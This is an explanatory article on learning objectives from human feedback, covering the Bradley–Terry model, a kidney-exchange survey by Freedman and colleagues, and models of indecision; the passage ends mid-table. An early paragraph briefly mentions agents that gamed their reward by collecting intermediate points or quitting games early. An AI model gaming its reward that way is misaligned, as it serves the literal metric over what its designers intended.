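# Learning an objective from human feedback and eliciting preferences from people

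## How an objective is learned from people's answers

Many computer programs work by making a number as large as possible. A program that matches kidney donors with patients looks for the matching with the highest total weight, and a program that controls a simulated robot tries movements and repeats those that earn points. The rule that turns an outcome into such a number is the program's objective function. Researchers tend to call it a utility function when it describes what a person values, and a reward function when it is used to train an agent (a program that chooses actions). A designer can write the objective down as a formula, or can ask people to judge particular outcomes and then fit a formula that explains their answers. The second approach is called preference learning or reward learning. When the fitted objective is then used to train an agent by trial and error, the method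 is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers use widely.

The usual reason for learning an objective from people's answers is that people are bad at writing one down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that piled up intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. These agents maximised exactly what their reward formula specified. For a household robot, it is hard to see what such a formula would contain.

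In other cases, the formula is easy to write but its weights are hard to justify. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) note in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that kidney exchanges, which arrange swaps among patients whose donors are incompatible with them, already use numerical weights, and that committees often set these ad hoc. People's answers might provide a good reason to choose one set of weights over another.

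### The parts of a method

Every such method begins with a question. Elicitation is the whole procedure of asking, including the wording, the answers on offer and the order. The designer then needs a response model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's objective produces their answers. Without this assumption, the answers can't be translated into values, because someone who picks patient a over patient b may think a's claim is slightly stronger or overwhelmingly stronger, or may have clicked by mistake. Finally, a computer searches for the objective function that best explains the answers under the response model, and an allocation algorithm or a training run maximises that function. The maximisation does not check the assumptions behind the fit, so if the fitted function is wrong about situations that nobody judged, the optimiser will still maximise it there.

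People can supply evidence in several forms. In a demonstration, a person performs the task. In a comparison, they say which of two options is better. In a ranking, they put three or more options in order. In a rating, they give one option a number or a verdict on its own. In a correction, they change something the system is doing, as when someone pushes a robot's arm away from a glass.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one response model can cover demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. They treat each act as an approximately optimal choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are two paths; in a demonstration, every path the person might have taken; and in a correction, every push the person might have given. The probability of choosing option $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(c))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$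 measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the chance of a mistake approaches zero. The model's weakness, as Jeon and colleagues concede, is that the designer has to guess the set of options for a demonstration or a correction, because nobody shows it to the person. A bad guess can distort the inferred reward.

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, and its limits are much of the reason researchers turned to comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues note that demonstrations generally do not determine a unique reward, that somebody has to be able to perform the task well, that the resulting agent struggles to outperform its teacher, and that people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019)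 gives the example of simulated bodies with many joints and no human shape, which people can hardly steer and whose individual movements they can hardly judge. Choosing the better of two short clips is much easier, and Christiano and colleagues based their training method on such choices in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017).

Comparisons also have an advantage over ratings because the other option gives the judge a fixed point of reference. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a trial of both on judgements of aesthetic quality. One annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 percent, so a 4 from one person hardly meant the same as a 4 from another. Comparisons agreed somewhat more closely with the group's consensus, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for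 ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) likewise found comparisons quicker and more consistent between raters. However, one comparison conveys at most a single bit of information, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which reward models trained on comparisons rewarded the wrong feature of the behaviour.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The most common response model for comparisons is nearly a century old. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each option $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ at

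$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An option with three times the strength of its rival wins three times in four. Strengths have to stay positive, which is a nuisance in computation, so AI researchers usually work with their logarithms, $r_i = \log p_i$, which can take any value. Substituting $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

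Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the scores. Economists call this formula the binary logit.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard derivation of the logistic curve. Suppose a person perceives each option's score plus a random disturbance, and picks the option with the higher sum. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. Normally distributed disturbances lead instead to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the exact shape of the curve matters little.

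To fit the scores, suppose people have given $N$ answers, and in answer $k$ write $w_k$ for the option chosen and $l_k$ for the one passed over. The model gives that answer the probability $\sigma(r_{w_k} - r_{l_k})$. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole collection is the product of $N$ such terms, and maximum likelihood means picking the scores that make the product largest. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Averaged over the answers, the quantity to minimise is the loss

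$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma(r_{w_k} - r_{l_k}).$$

An answer with probability 0.9 under the current scores adds about 0.11 to the sum, while an answer with probability 0.1 adds 2.30, so surprising answers affect the scores most. In a chatbot's reward model, a neural network computes $r$ from the text of a prompt and a response, and training adjusts the network instead of a short table of scores. The loss is the same, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such training as logistic regression on reward differences.

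The minimum has a property that anyone can check by hand. The slope of $\log \sigma(x)$ is $1 - \sigma(x)$, so each win of $i$ over $j$ pushes $r_i$ up by $1 - P(i \succ j)$ and each defeat pushes it down by $P(i \succ j)$. The pushes cancel when every option's predicted number of wins equals the number it actually had. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, write the same condition as

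$$p_i = \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_j m_{ij}/(p_i + p_j)},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the number of times people compared $i$ with $j$. Zermelo's own method was to start from any positive strengths and apply this formula over and over until they settled.

### Three patients

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three imaginary patients, a, b and c, before applying it to a real survey. For each pair, 100 participants choose who should receive a kidney. They choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. With a's score fixed at 1.00, the fitted scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c.

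| Pair | Observed frequency | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.63 | 1.00 / 1.57 ≈ 0.64 |
| a over c | 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71 |
| b over c | 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.97 ≈ 0.59 |

The fitted scores predict the correct win totals, as they should. For example, a won 135 of its 200 contests, and the scores predict 135. But each predicted frequency is slightly off, and no other scores would match all three. Under the model, the odds of a over b are $p_a/p_b$ and the odds of b over c are $p_b/p_c$. Their product is $p_a/p_c$, the odds of a over c, so the odds for any two pairs determine the odds for the third. Here, participants chose a over b 63 times in 100, which gives odds of 1.70, and b over c 58 times in 100, which gives odds of 1.38. The product is 2.35, which implies that a would beat c about 70 times in 100, but participants chose a 72 times. Freedman and colleagues explain that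 three scores, one of them fixed by convention, leave only two adjustable numbers to reproduce three frequencies.

These misses do not count against the model in the example. Each is about two-thirds of a percentage point, and with 100 choices per pair, chance alone commonly moves a frequency by four or five points. If 10,000 choices per pair had produced the same percentages, the misses would count against the model, because a discrepancy of that size would then arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

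Only relative scores have meaning. If all three scores are multiplied by ten, a still beats b with probability 10/15.7, or 0.64. On the logarithmic scale, this is equivalent to adding the same constant to every score. The scores therefore show which options people tend to pick, but not whether any of them is good.

Even the ratios are easy to misread. If a has 1.75 times the strength of b, the odds that a participant picks a are 1.75 to 1, but a transplant for a is not necessarily worth 1.75 transplants for b. If all participants thought patient a's claim was slightly stronger and never made a mistake, a would win every comparison and the best-fitting ratio would be infinite. Han and colleagues state the general condition for a finite, unique fit: however the options are divided into two groups, each group must contain an option that has been chosen at least once over an option in the other.

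### What can go wrong with an answer

Describing a person's values with scores assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one to the other. They are transitive if a person who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. If the list of options is finite, these two assumptions guarantee that the options can be scored so that the person always prefers the one with the higher score. Such scores are impossible for someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, because a's score would have to be higher than itself.

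The Bradley–Terry model predicts only probabilities, so it allows single answers to form a circle, with a chosen over b, b over c and c over a. With the fitted scores above, three independent answers, one per pair, would form a circle about 21 percent of the time. The model does not allow a stable circle, in which most people make each of those choices. Besides transitivity, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions that a single number determines preference, that only differences in that number matter, and that answers to different pairs are independent, and it warns that these often fail in practice.

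The objective that a computer fits to a person's answers can differ from the person's own objective for four reasons. The simplest is random error, as when a participant means to choose a but clicks on b. The second is indecision, which means declining to state a strict preference, whatever the reason. For example, a participant who cannot weigh youth against health would leave the question blank if the form allowed it. The third is change over time. A participant might choose a in March and b in April, having come to think that age should not count. The fourth is misspecification, which occurs when people's decisions don't fit the response model or class of functions that the designer assumed. For example, a participant might hold heavy drinking against young patients only, while the fitted function gives drinking the same weight at every age.

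The Bradley–Terry model allows for random error, but a fit also treats indecision, second thoughts and misspecification as random error, and the scores don't show the difference. For example, the 63 choices of a over b could come from 100 participants who all lean slightly towards a and often err. Alternatively, 63 might firmly prefer a and 37 firmly prefer b. Or 26 might firmly prefer a, while the other 74 have no preference and split evenly because the form makes them choose. All three cases yield 63 to 37 and hence the same scores, although nobody prefers b in the third.

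The difference surely matters for an allocation algorithm. Where 37 people firmly disagree with 63, the fitted scores amount to a compromise that nobody chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that when preferences differ between groups, reward learning of the Bradley–Terry type can behave like a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for trading one group's wishes against another's.

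Collecting ten times as many answers of the same kind would not separate the three crowds. A different question might, such as one that lets people decline to choose or one that shows the same person the same pair twice. But even this assumes that people have settled preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research, notably by Lichtenstein and Slovic, indicating that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the results vary with how they are asked. To the extent that people do this, the designer's choice of question partly creates the objective it was meant to measure.

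## Setting priorities for a kidney exchange from survey choices

A patient who needs a kidney may have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but has the wrong blood type. A kidney exchange lets such patients trade donors. Suppose patient 1 has blood type B and a donor of type A, while patient 2 has type A and a donor of type B. Each donor can give to the other's patient but not to their own. Three or four pairs can also trade in a ring. Surgeons have to perform all the transplants in a ring at once, because a donor might otherwise back out after their own patient had received a kidney. Exchanges therefore keep the rings short. Many exchanges also run chains, which begin with an altruistic donor who isn't paired with a patient.

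Each pair can take part in only one trade, and the exchange usually looks for the set of trades with the highest total weight. If every transplant has the same weight, that is the set with the most transplants. Once the rules allow rings of three, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and exchanges use optimisation software.

Often, different sets of trades produce the same maximum number of transplants but give kidneys to different patients. Suppose a third pair joins, again with a patient of type B and a donor of type A. Pair 2 can now trade with pair 1 or with pair 3, but not with both. Two patients receive kidneys either way, and one patient of type B goes without. Standard software picks between the two trades arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use ordinary people's values to break such ties. The national US exchange already sets weights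 based on many factors, including which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ.

### Which attributes may count

The researchers first had to decide what to tell people about the patients. They asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. They discarded attributes that the US algorithm already uses, such as medical compatibility. They also discarded any category that more people wanted to exclude than include, such as race, which most participants did not find acceptable. Eight categories remained.

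| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health the patient can control | 53 | 5 |
| Other health, unrelated to the kidneys | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the top three categories because support dropped sharply after the third. Participants listed whatever came to mind, though, so the table doesn't measure how many would support each category if asked. The researchers point out that 30 people might have said yes to a direct question about criminal records, although only nine thought of it. The instructions also gave age as an example, which probably inflated its lead. Those who mentioned dependents favoured counting them by 18 to 5, so that category missed the top three because few people thought of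 it, not because many objected.

An attribute lost at this step cannot be recovered later, so if the survey never mentions a patient's children, they cannot affect the scores. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares the choices of AI systems with those of people, included dependents along with age and drinking, and suggests that the dependents attribute may capture moral concern that extends beyond the patient. The survey by Freedman and colleagues could not detect such concern.

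The filter also helps keep racial bias out of the algorithm. If the descriptions had included race, the algorithm might have learned to use it, and many people who show racial bias in their choices would not want a machine to copy it. Freedman and colleagues concede that leaving race out does not rule out subtler forms of bias.

### Eight patients and 28 questions

The researchers gave each category two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. Drinking represented everything that people do to their own health. These values combine into eight profiles, which make 28 pairs. A new group of 289 Mechanical Turk workers each judged all 28 pairs in random order and had to pick one patient from each, which yielded 8,092 choices.

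The researchers then pooled the answers and fitted Bradley–Terry scores, with the top profile fixed at 1.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
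| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Position on the screen made little difference. Half the participants saw each pair in the opposite order, and Freedman (2017) fitted scores to each half separately in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, the thesis behind the project. The scores never differed by more than 0.016 between the halves, and both produced the same ranking.

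Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler model, in which each disadvantage multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor. The column of these attribute-based scores seems to be in the wrong order in both the 2018 conference version and the journal version. Under this model, the score of a young heavy drinker with cancer should equal the score of a healthy young heavy drinker times that of a young light drinker with cancer. The scores printed for the latter two patients are 0.291 and 0.132, which multiply to 0.038, but the score printed for the young heavy drinker with cancer is 0.089.

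The printed scores make sense if their column follows the researchers' numbering of the profiles while the rows are in order of popularity. The raw counts in Freedman's thesis support this. In the 16 pairs where one patient drank more than the other, participants chose the lighter drinker 3,590 times out of 4,624. The reordered scores predict 3,595 and the printed ones about 2,760. In the corrected order, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and cancer by 0.29. The ordering error did not affect the simulations, which used the direct scores in the table above.

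The direct scores have a different problem. They rank the healthy, light-drinking 70-year-old above the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer and predict only about 98 votes for the 30-year-old, but participants preferred the 30-year-old by 151 to 138. That lead is small enough to be chance, but chance would hardly ever produce a gap as large as the one between 98 predicted votes and 151 actual votes.

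The comparisons that required no trade-off explain this result. Three of the 70-year-old's seven opponents were also 70 but worse off in drinking, health or both, and he beat each of them with at least 259 of 289 votes. The 30-year-old lost heavily to three opponents who were also 30 but better off in drinking, health or both. In the comparisons that did require a trade-off, the 30-year-old won 556 of 867 choices and the 70-year-old only 306. The near-unanimous answers outweighed these choices in the fit, though people may merely have agreed on small differences. A majority vote on each pair would instead have favored the younger patient in all 16 pairs that differed in age.

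### Breaking ties without trading one patient against two

The adapted algorithm solves the matching problem twice. The first time, every transplant has a weight of 1, and the program records $Q$, the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. The second time, it looks for the matching with the highest total score among those that still reach $Q$. If $x_c$ is 1 when the program selects trade $c$ and 0 when it does not, $|c|$ is the number of pairs in the trade, and $s_v$ is the score of the patient in pair $v$, the second problem is

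$$\max \sum_c \Big(\sum_{v \in c} s_v\Big)\, x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \ni v} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v, \qquad \sum_c |c|\, x_c \ge Q.$$

The first constraint keeps each pair to one trade, and the second prevents the scores from reducing the number of transplants. When a pair could join either a three-way ring or a two-way swap, the program always chooses the ring, even if the other patient in the swap has a score of 1 and the other two patients in the ring have scores near zero.

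Freedman and colleagues insisted on the second constraint because every survey question offered one kidney and two patients, so the answers didn't show whether a participant would give up two patients of one kind to save one of another. Without the constraint, the program would have made such trades anyway. It would have chosen one patient with the top profile over four young light drinkers with cancer, whose scores sum to 0.945, or even over 361 patients with the bottom profile. The researchers also warn against reading the ratios between scores as ratios of importance.

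They objected to the evidence, not necessarily to the trade itself. Freedman's thesis claims that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults. It proposes that a survey comparing groups of different sizes could justify dropping the constraint.

When two matchings are the same size, the program still compares their total scores, so one patient's high score can offset another's low score. For example, a matching that saves one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile has a total of 1.003. A matching that saves two young light drinkers with cancer has a total of 0.473, so the program chooses the first. The survey did not include that choice either.

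### What changed in the simulations

The researchers tested the scores in a simulated pool that resembled the national US exchange. Pairs arrived and left each day, and the program matched those it could. Only half of the matches led to a transplant, because real matches often fail at the last minute, for instance when a surgeon rejects the organ. The researchers ran both the standard and the adapted algorithm 20 times over five simulated years.

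The standard and adapted algorithms both matched about 61.7% of pairs. The totals could have differed, since the choice of patients on one day affects who is left to match on the next. The standard algorithm matched patients with every profile at about that rate, while the adapted one matched those with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile.

Nearly all of the difference between the two algorithms was in pairs that are hard to match. A patient with blood type O can only receive a kidney from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can only give to a type AB patient. Freedman and colleagues call pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor "underdemanded". For these pairs, a high score substantially raised the chance of a match and a low score reduced it. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms, presumably because they have enough possible partners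 to find a match anyway. So a patient's drinking would hardly matter for most blood types, but it could decide which type O patients get a transplant.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the ranking but replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993. These weights would favor the two young light drinkers with cancer over the mixed pair of patients from the earlier example, with a total of 1.998 against 1.993. But over five simulated years the matchings hardly changed, and other weights with the same ranking also made little difference, so the size of the gaps between weights evidently seldom affected the choice of matching.

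This is reassuring because the sizes of the scores are hard to interpret as moral values. It also means that the results depend almost entirely on the ranking, which is doubtful where the scores and the head-to-head votes disagree.

### Who answered, and what they were answering

Freedman and colleagues describe their participants as very diverse, and those in the second survey ranged in age from 19 to 70 and in politics from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. But according to Freedman's thesis, almost half the participants were between 26 and 35, and nearly three-quarters were white. The researchers did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They thought that patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff should have a say, and that whoever makes the judgments should be able to ask an expert about matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

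Some evidence suggests that the choice of respondents matters. *Israeli Medical Experts’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs* compares experts' answers with the public's. In one question, patient A had waited four years and had a 70% chance of a successful transplant, while patient B had waited one year and had a 90% chance. The experts favoured A by 60% to 40%, whereas the public leaned towards B by 45% to 39%. This reversal might not hold in a larger sample, because the experts' percentages on the first five questions are all multiples of four, which suggests a panel of about 25.

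The people affected can also help choose the attributes. Tong, Jan and colleagues (2012), in *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, brought together 37 Australian dialysis patients and transplant recipients in six groups, asked them to name and rank their own criteria, and analysed their reasons. A discussion like this might have kept dependents as an attribute, because one person who thinks of an attribute can suggest it to the others.

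Another assumption, which gets less attention, is that choices about a waiting list carry over to an exchange. In the survey, a kidney became available and went to one of two strangers on a list. In the exchange, every patient (except at the start of a chain) arrives with a donor whose kidney will go to someone else. A participant might well think that bringing a donor gives a patient a claim that drinking should not weaken, but the survey didn't prompt them to consider this. It also stipulated that both patients had joined the list at the same time, so the scores can't show how much extra waiting, if any, should make up for being 70. *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* (Clark, Leech and colleagues, 2012) reports that newer rules in Britain and the United States make waiting time a primary factor in allocating kidneys from deceased donors.

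### One score for people who disagree

The fitted scores describe a single imaginary judge who always breaks a tie in favour of the top profile, but the real participants were less uniform. According to the counts in Freedman's thesis, 14 of the 289 participants chose the patient with the bottom profile over the one with the top profile, whereas the scores predict that fewer than one would.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, addressed this by fitting a whole range of judges to the same survey data. The method comes from economics, where researchers use it to estimate demand for products among consumers with different tastes. Each person has three weights, one each for youth, light drinking and health, collected in a vector $\beta$. Across the population, the weights follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If $x_i$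 lists which of the three advantages patient $i$ has, and $c(i,j)$ is the patient whom a participant chose from $i$ and $j$, the probability of all that participant's answers is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim N(\mu, \Sigma)}\left[\prod_{i,j} \frac{e^{x_{c(i,j)} \cdot \beta}}{e^{x_i \cdot \beta} + e^{x_j \cdot \beta}}\right].$$

The fraction is the familiar logistic choice rule. Unlike the pooled fit, which ignored who gave which answer, this formula applies the same $\beta$ to all 28 of a person's answers before averaging over people. It can therefore distinguish a participant who favours the healthy patient in every question from a group of people whose scattered answers give the same totals.

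Whenever a pair enters the pool, the matching program draws a new $\beta$ from the fitted distribution and uses it to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney. The draw represents a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor. The program still maximizes the number of transplants.

Freedman compared this method with the single set of scores and with equal weights, in 50 simulated runs of five years each. All three matched about 62% of patients. Under the single set of scores, patients with the top profile almost always found a match. Random draws reduced that advantage and gave patients with unpopular profiles a better chance. Freedman also ranked each recipient from 1 to 8 by the weights drawn for that donation. The median rank was 4.06 with equal weights, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 3.24 with random draws.

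The lower rank is weaker evidence than it looks. The program with random draws had a large advantage because it chose matchings to score well on the same weights that Freedman then used to judge them, while the other two ignored those weights. The result confirms that the method does what it was designed to do, but nobody asked participants whether they would be happier with the outcome. They might object that two identical patients could fare differently because the program happened to draw different weights. But a lottery that follows the spread of opinion gives some influence to people whom the single ranking always overrules, and that seems fairer to them.

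It also gives influence to people who were not paying attention. The quickest participant finished the second survey in a minute and a half, or about three seconds a question. About 20 people clicking at random would give the less popular patient in every pair roughly ten votes, and the smallest minority in any of the 28 pairs was nine. Much of the dissent on the easy questions could therefore be carelessness. The new model would represent a careless participant as someone with weights near zero. Because the program rescales each draw to run from 0 to 1, a draw with almost no preference between patients can influence a matching as much as a draw with a strong one.

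Carelessness can't explain the close votes, such as the 151 to 138 split between the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer and the healthy 70-year-old. Some of those participants may have had no preference, but the form did not let them say so.

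## Letting people decline to choose between two patients

A survey can offer a third answer to people who don't want to pick either patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) did this in two studies of kidney allocation. Four of them had also worked on the survey by Freedman and colleagues, which used much the same task. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of child dependents, an attribute the earlier survey had left out. They also read in the instructions that a patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year.

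In the first study, 122 Mechanical Turk workers answered the same 15 questions. Sixty of them had to choose a patient. The other 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and they did so 275 times, or in about three answers out of ten. (The appendix gives slightly smaller groups, but only 60 and 62 match the number of answers.)

### What a coin flip is worth

An analyst who wants ordinary comparisons has two easy ways to remove the coin flips. One is to drop them, which assumes the undecided participants would have split like everyone else if the form had forced them to choose. The other is to count each flip as half a vote for each patient, which assumes these participants would have picked at random. In the table, the majority patient is the one who got more votes on a question.

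| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin allowed, flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin allowed, flips as half-votes | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

Neither shortcut reproduces the forced answers. Dropping the flips makes the majority look larger than it was in the forced group, and counting them as half-votes makes it look smaller. McElfresh and colleagues tested both shortcuts with Pearson's chi-squared test and rejected each at p < 0.01.

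That test treats all the answers as independent, but each participant gave up to 15 of them. Someone who always favours parents, for instance, may side with the majority on many questions for the same reason, so 15 answers from one person are less informative than one answer each from 15 people. The printed totals give a test statistic of 8.5 against dropping and 11.1 against half-votes, and anything above 3.8 is significant at the 5% level. The result against dropping would no longer be significant if answers from the same person had a correlation of about 0.1, and the result against half-votes would no longer be significant at a correlation of about 0.13.

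This problem doesn't affect the results for a single question, because each person answered it only once. On question 10, which drew the most coin flips, 54 participants in the forced group chose the majority patient and 6 chose the minority patient. In the other group, 22 chose the majority patient, 5 chose the minority patient and 35 flipped a coin. If those who flipped would otherwise have chosen at random, about 22 of the 60 forced votes should have gone to the minority patient, instead of 6. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large, even on the most extreme of 15 questions, so there is still good evidence against counting coin flips as half-votes. The evidence against dropping coin flips is weaker. The majority share was higher after dropping them on 13 of the 15 questions, but no single question is conclusive.

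Question 10 fits an example from McElfresh and colleagues in which two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, while most of those who could flip a coin did so. They evidently noticed the extra drink, and some would have used it to break the tie if they had been forced to choose, but they did not think it should decide who gets a kidney. The researchers argue that a survey that forces a choice is in this respect biased against people who drink a little more.

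The same patient led on every question in both groups, so forcing a choice never changed the winner in this study. It could elsewhere. In the researchers' invented example, X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone has to choose, but loses by 5 votes to 4 when seven voters decline. Forcing a choice can also be a problem for a kidney exchange even if the winner stays the same. For the pair in question 10, most participants wanted something close to the arbitrary tie-breaking of standard software, but an algorithm using scores from a forced survey would favour the lighter drinker every time.

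### Reasons for declining

Philosophers mostly discuss coin tosses in symmetrical dilemmas, such as a parent who can save only one of two children. But people also decline to choose between options that differ. McElfresh and colleagues collect several explanations from psychology and economics. The options may be so close in value that the person can't tell which is better. Both may be bad, as when a shopper dislikes every product on the shelf. Both may be so good that giving up either is painful. Or each may be better in a different way, as with a younger patient without children and an older one with two.

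A participant might also flip a coin to avoid playing God, or because a lottery seems the fairest way to allocate a kidney. These motives may have little to do with how good the options are. The survey's wording does not separate these motives from the others, because "flip a coin" can be read as refusing to decide or as proposing a way to decide.

To turn some of these explanations into response models, the researchers gave each possible answer a score: $S_1$ for choosing patient $i$, $S_2$ for choosing patient $j$ and $S_0$ for flipping a coin. With the same random disturbances as in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of answer $r$ is

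$$P(r) = \frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_0} + e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}.$$

The five models differ only in their scores. In the table, $u(i)$ is the value the person attaches to patient $i$, $u_n(i)$ is the part of that value due to attribute $n$, and $\lambda$ is a threshold. Swapping the patients in $S_1$ gives $S_2$.

| Model | The person tends to flip a coin when | $S_1$ | $S_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the values are close | $u(i)-u(j)$ | $\lambda$ |
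| Max-δ | the values are far apart | $u(i)-u(j)$ | $2\lvert u(i)-u(j)\rvert-\lambda$ |
| Min-U | both values are low | $u(i)$ | $\lambda$ |
| Max-U | both values are high | $u(i)$ | $2\min\{u(i),u(j)\}-\lambda$ |
| Dom | neither patient is better on every attribute | $\min_n\,(u_n(i)-u_n(j))$ | $\lambda$ |

Max-δ has no theory behind it, and the researchers included it for completeness. The printed scoring formula for Max-U doesn't quite match its description. Under that formula, flipping a coin scores highest only if the less valued patient's value exceeds the threshold by at least the gap between the two patients' values, so the values have to be close as well as high. A proof in the appendix uses different scores that match the description.

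Suppose a person follows Min-δ with a threshold of 0.5 and values the two patients at 1.0 and 0.6. The scores are 0.4 for choosing the better patient, −0.4 for choosing the other and 0.5 for flipping a coin. Their exponentials are 1.49, 0.67 and 1.65, which add to 3.81. The person therefore chooses the better patient 39% of the time, chooses the other 18% of the time and flips a coin 43% of the time.

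### What a forced answer conceals

McElfresh and colleagues assume that people are just as indecisive when the form has no coin. A person who would have flipped one then does one of two things. With probability $q$, they resample, which means that they consider the question afresh until they arrive at one of the patients. Otherwise, they pick a patient at random. The probability of choosing $i$ is then

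$$P_{\text{forced}}(i \succ j) = q\,\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{S_1}+\tfrac{1}{2}e^{S_0}}{e^{S_0}+e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}.$$

The equation in the paper swaps $q$ and $1-q$ relative to the text and appendix. The error probably did no harm, because $q$ could take any value between 0 and 1 during fitting, so the swap changes what the fitted $q$ means but not how well the model fits.

If the person in the example resamples, they choose the better patient with probability 1.49/2.16, or 69%. If they pick at random instead, the probability is the original 39% plus half of the 43%, or 61%. The same values and threshold can therefore produce different forced answers.

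Resampling gives the same result as dropping the coin flips, and picking at random gives the same result as counting each flip as half a vote. In the first study, the forced majority was 83%, about midway between the 77% from half-votes and the 89% from dropping the flips, as it would be if participants resampled roughly half the time. They seem to have resampled more often on question 10, where the forced majority was 90%, compared with 64% for half-votes and 81% among the 27 participants who made a choice when they could have flipped a coin.

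### Fitting the models to individuals

The second study tested the five models on a larger set of answers. The researchers recruited 150 people who could flip a coin and 153 who could not. As an attention check, they excluded anyone who gave a kidney to a patient who was already dead, leaving 132 people in each group. Each participant judged 40 pairs of patients with randomly generated attributes. In the coin group, 26 participants never used the coin, so the researchers compared the models on the other 106.

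For each participant, the researchers fitted every model to 20 of the answers and used it to predict the other 20. The value of a patient was a weighted sum of the three attributes. For comparison, the researchers also included the standard logit, random guessing and a small neural network. The table shows how many participants each model fitted best and its median score on the other 20 answers. The score is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's actual answer, so values closer to zero are better. Guessing among three answers scores −1.10, and guessing between two scores −0.69.

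| Model | Coin allowed: best fit for | Median score | Forced: best fit for | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 29 | −0.85 | 26 | −0.47 |
| Max-δ | 11 | −0.90 | 31 | −0.47 |
| Min-U | 8 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Max-U | 22 | −0.83 | 1 | −0.55 |
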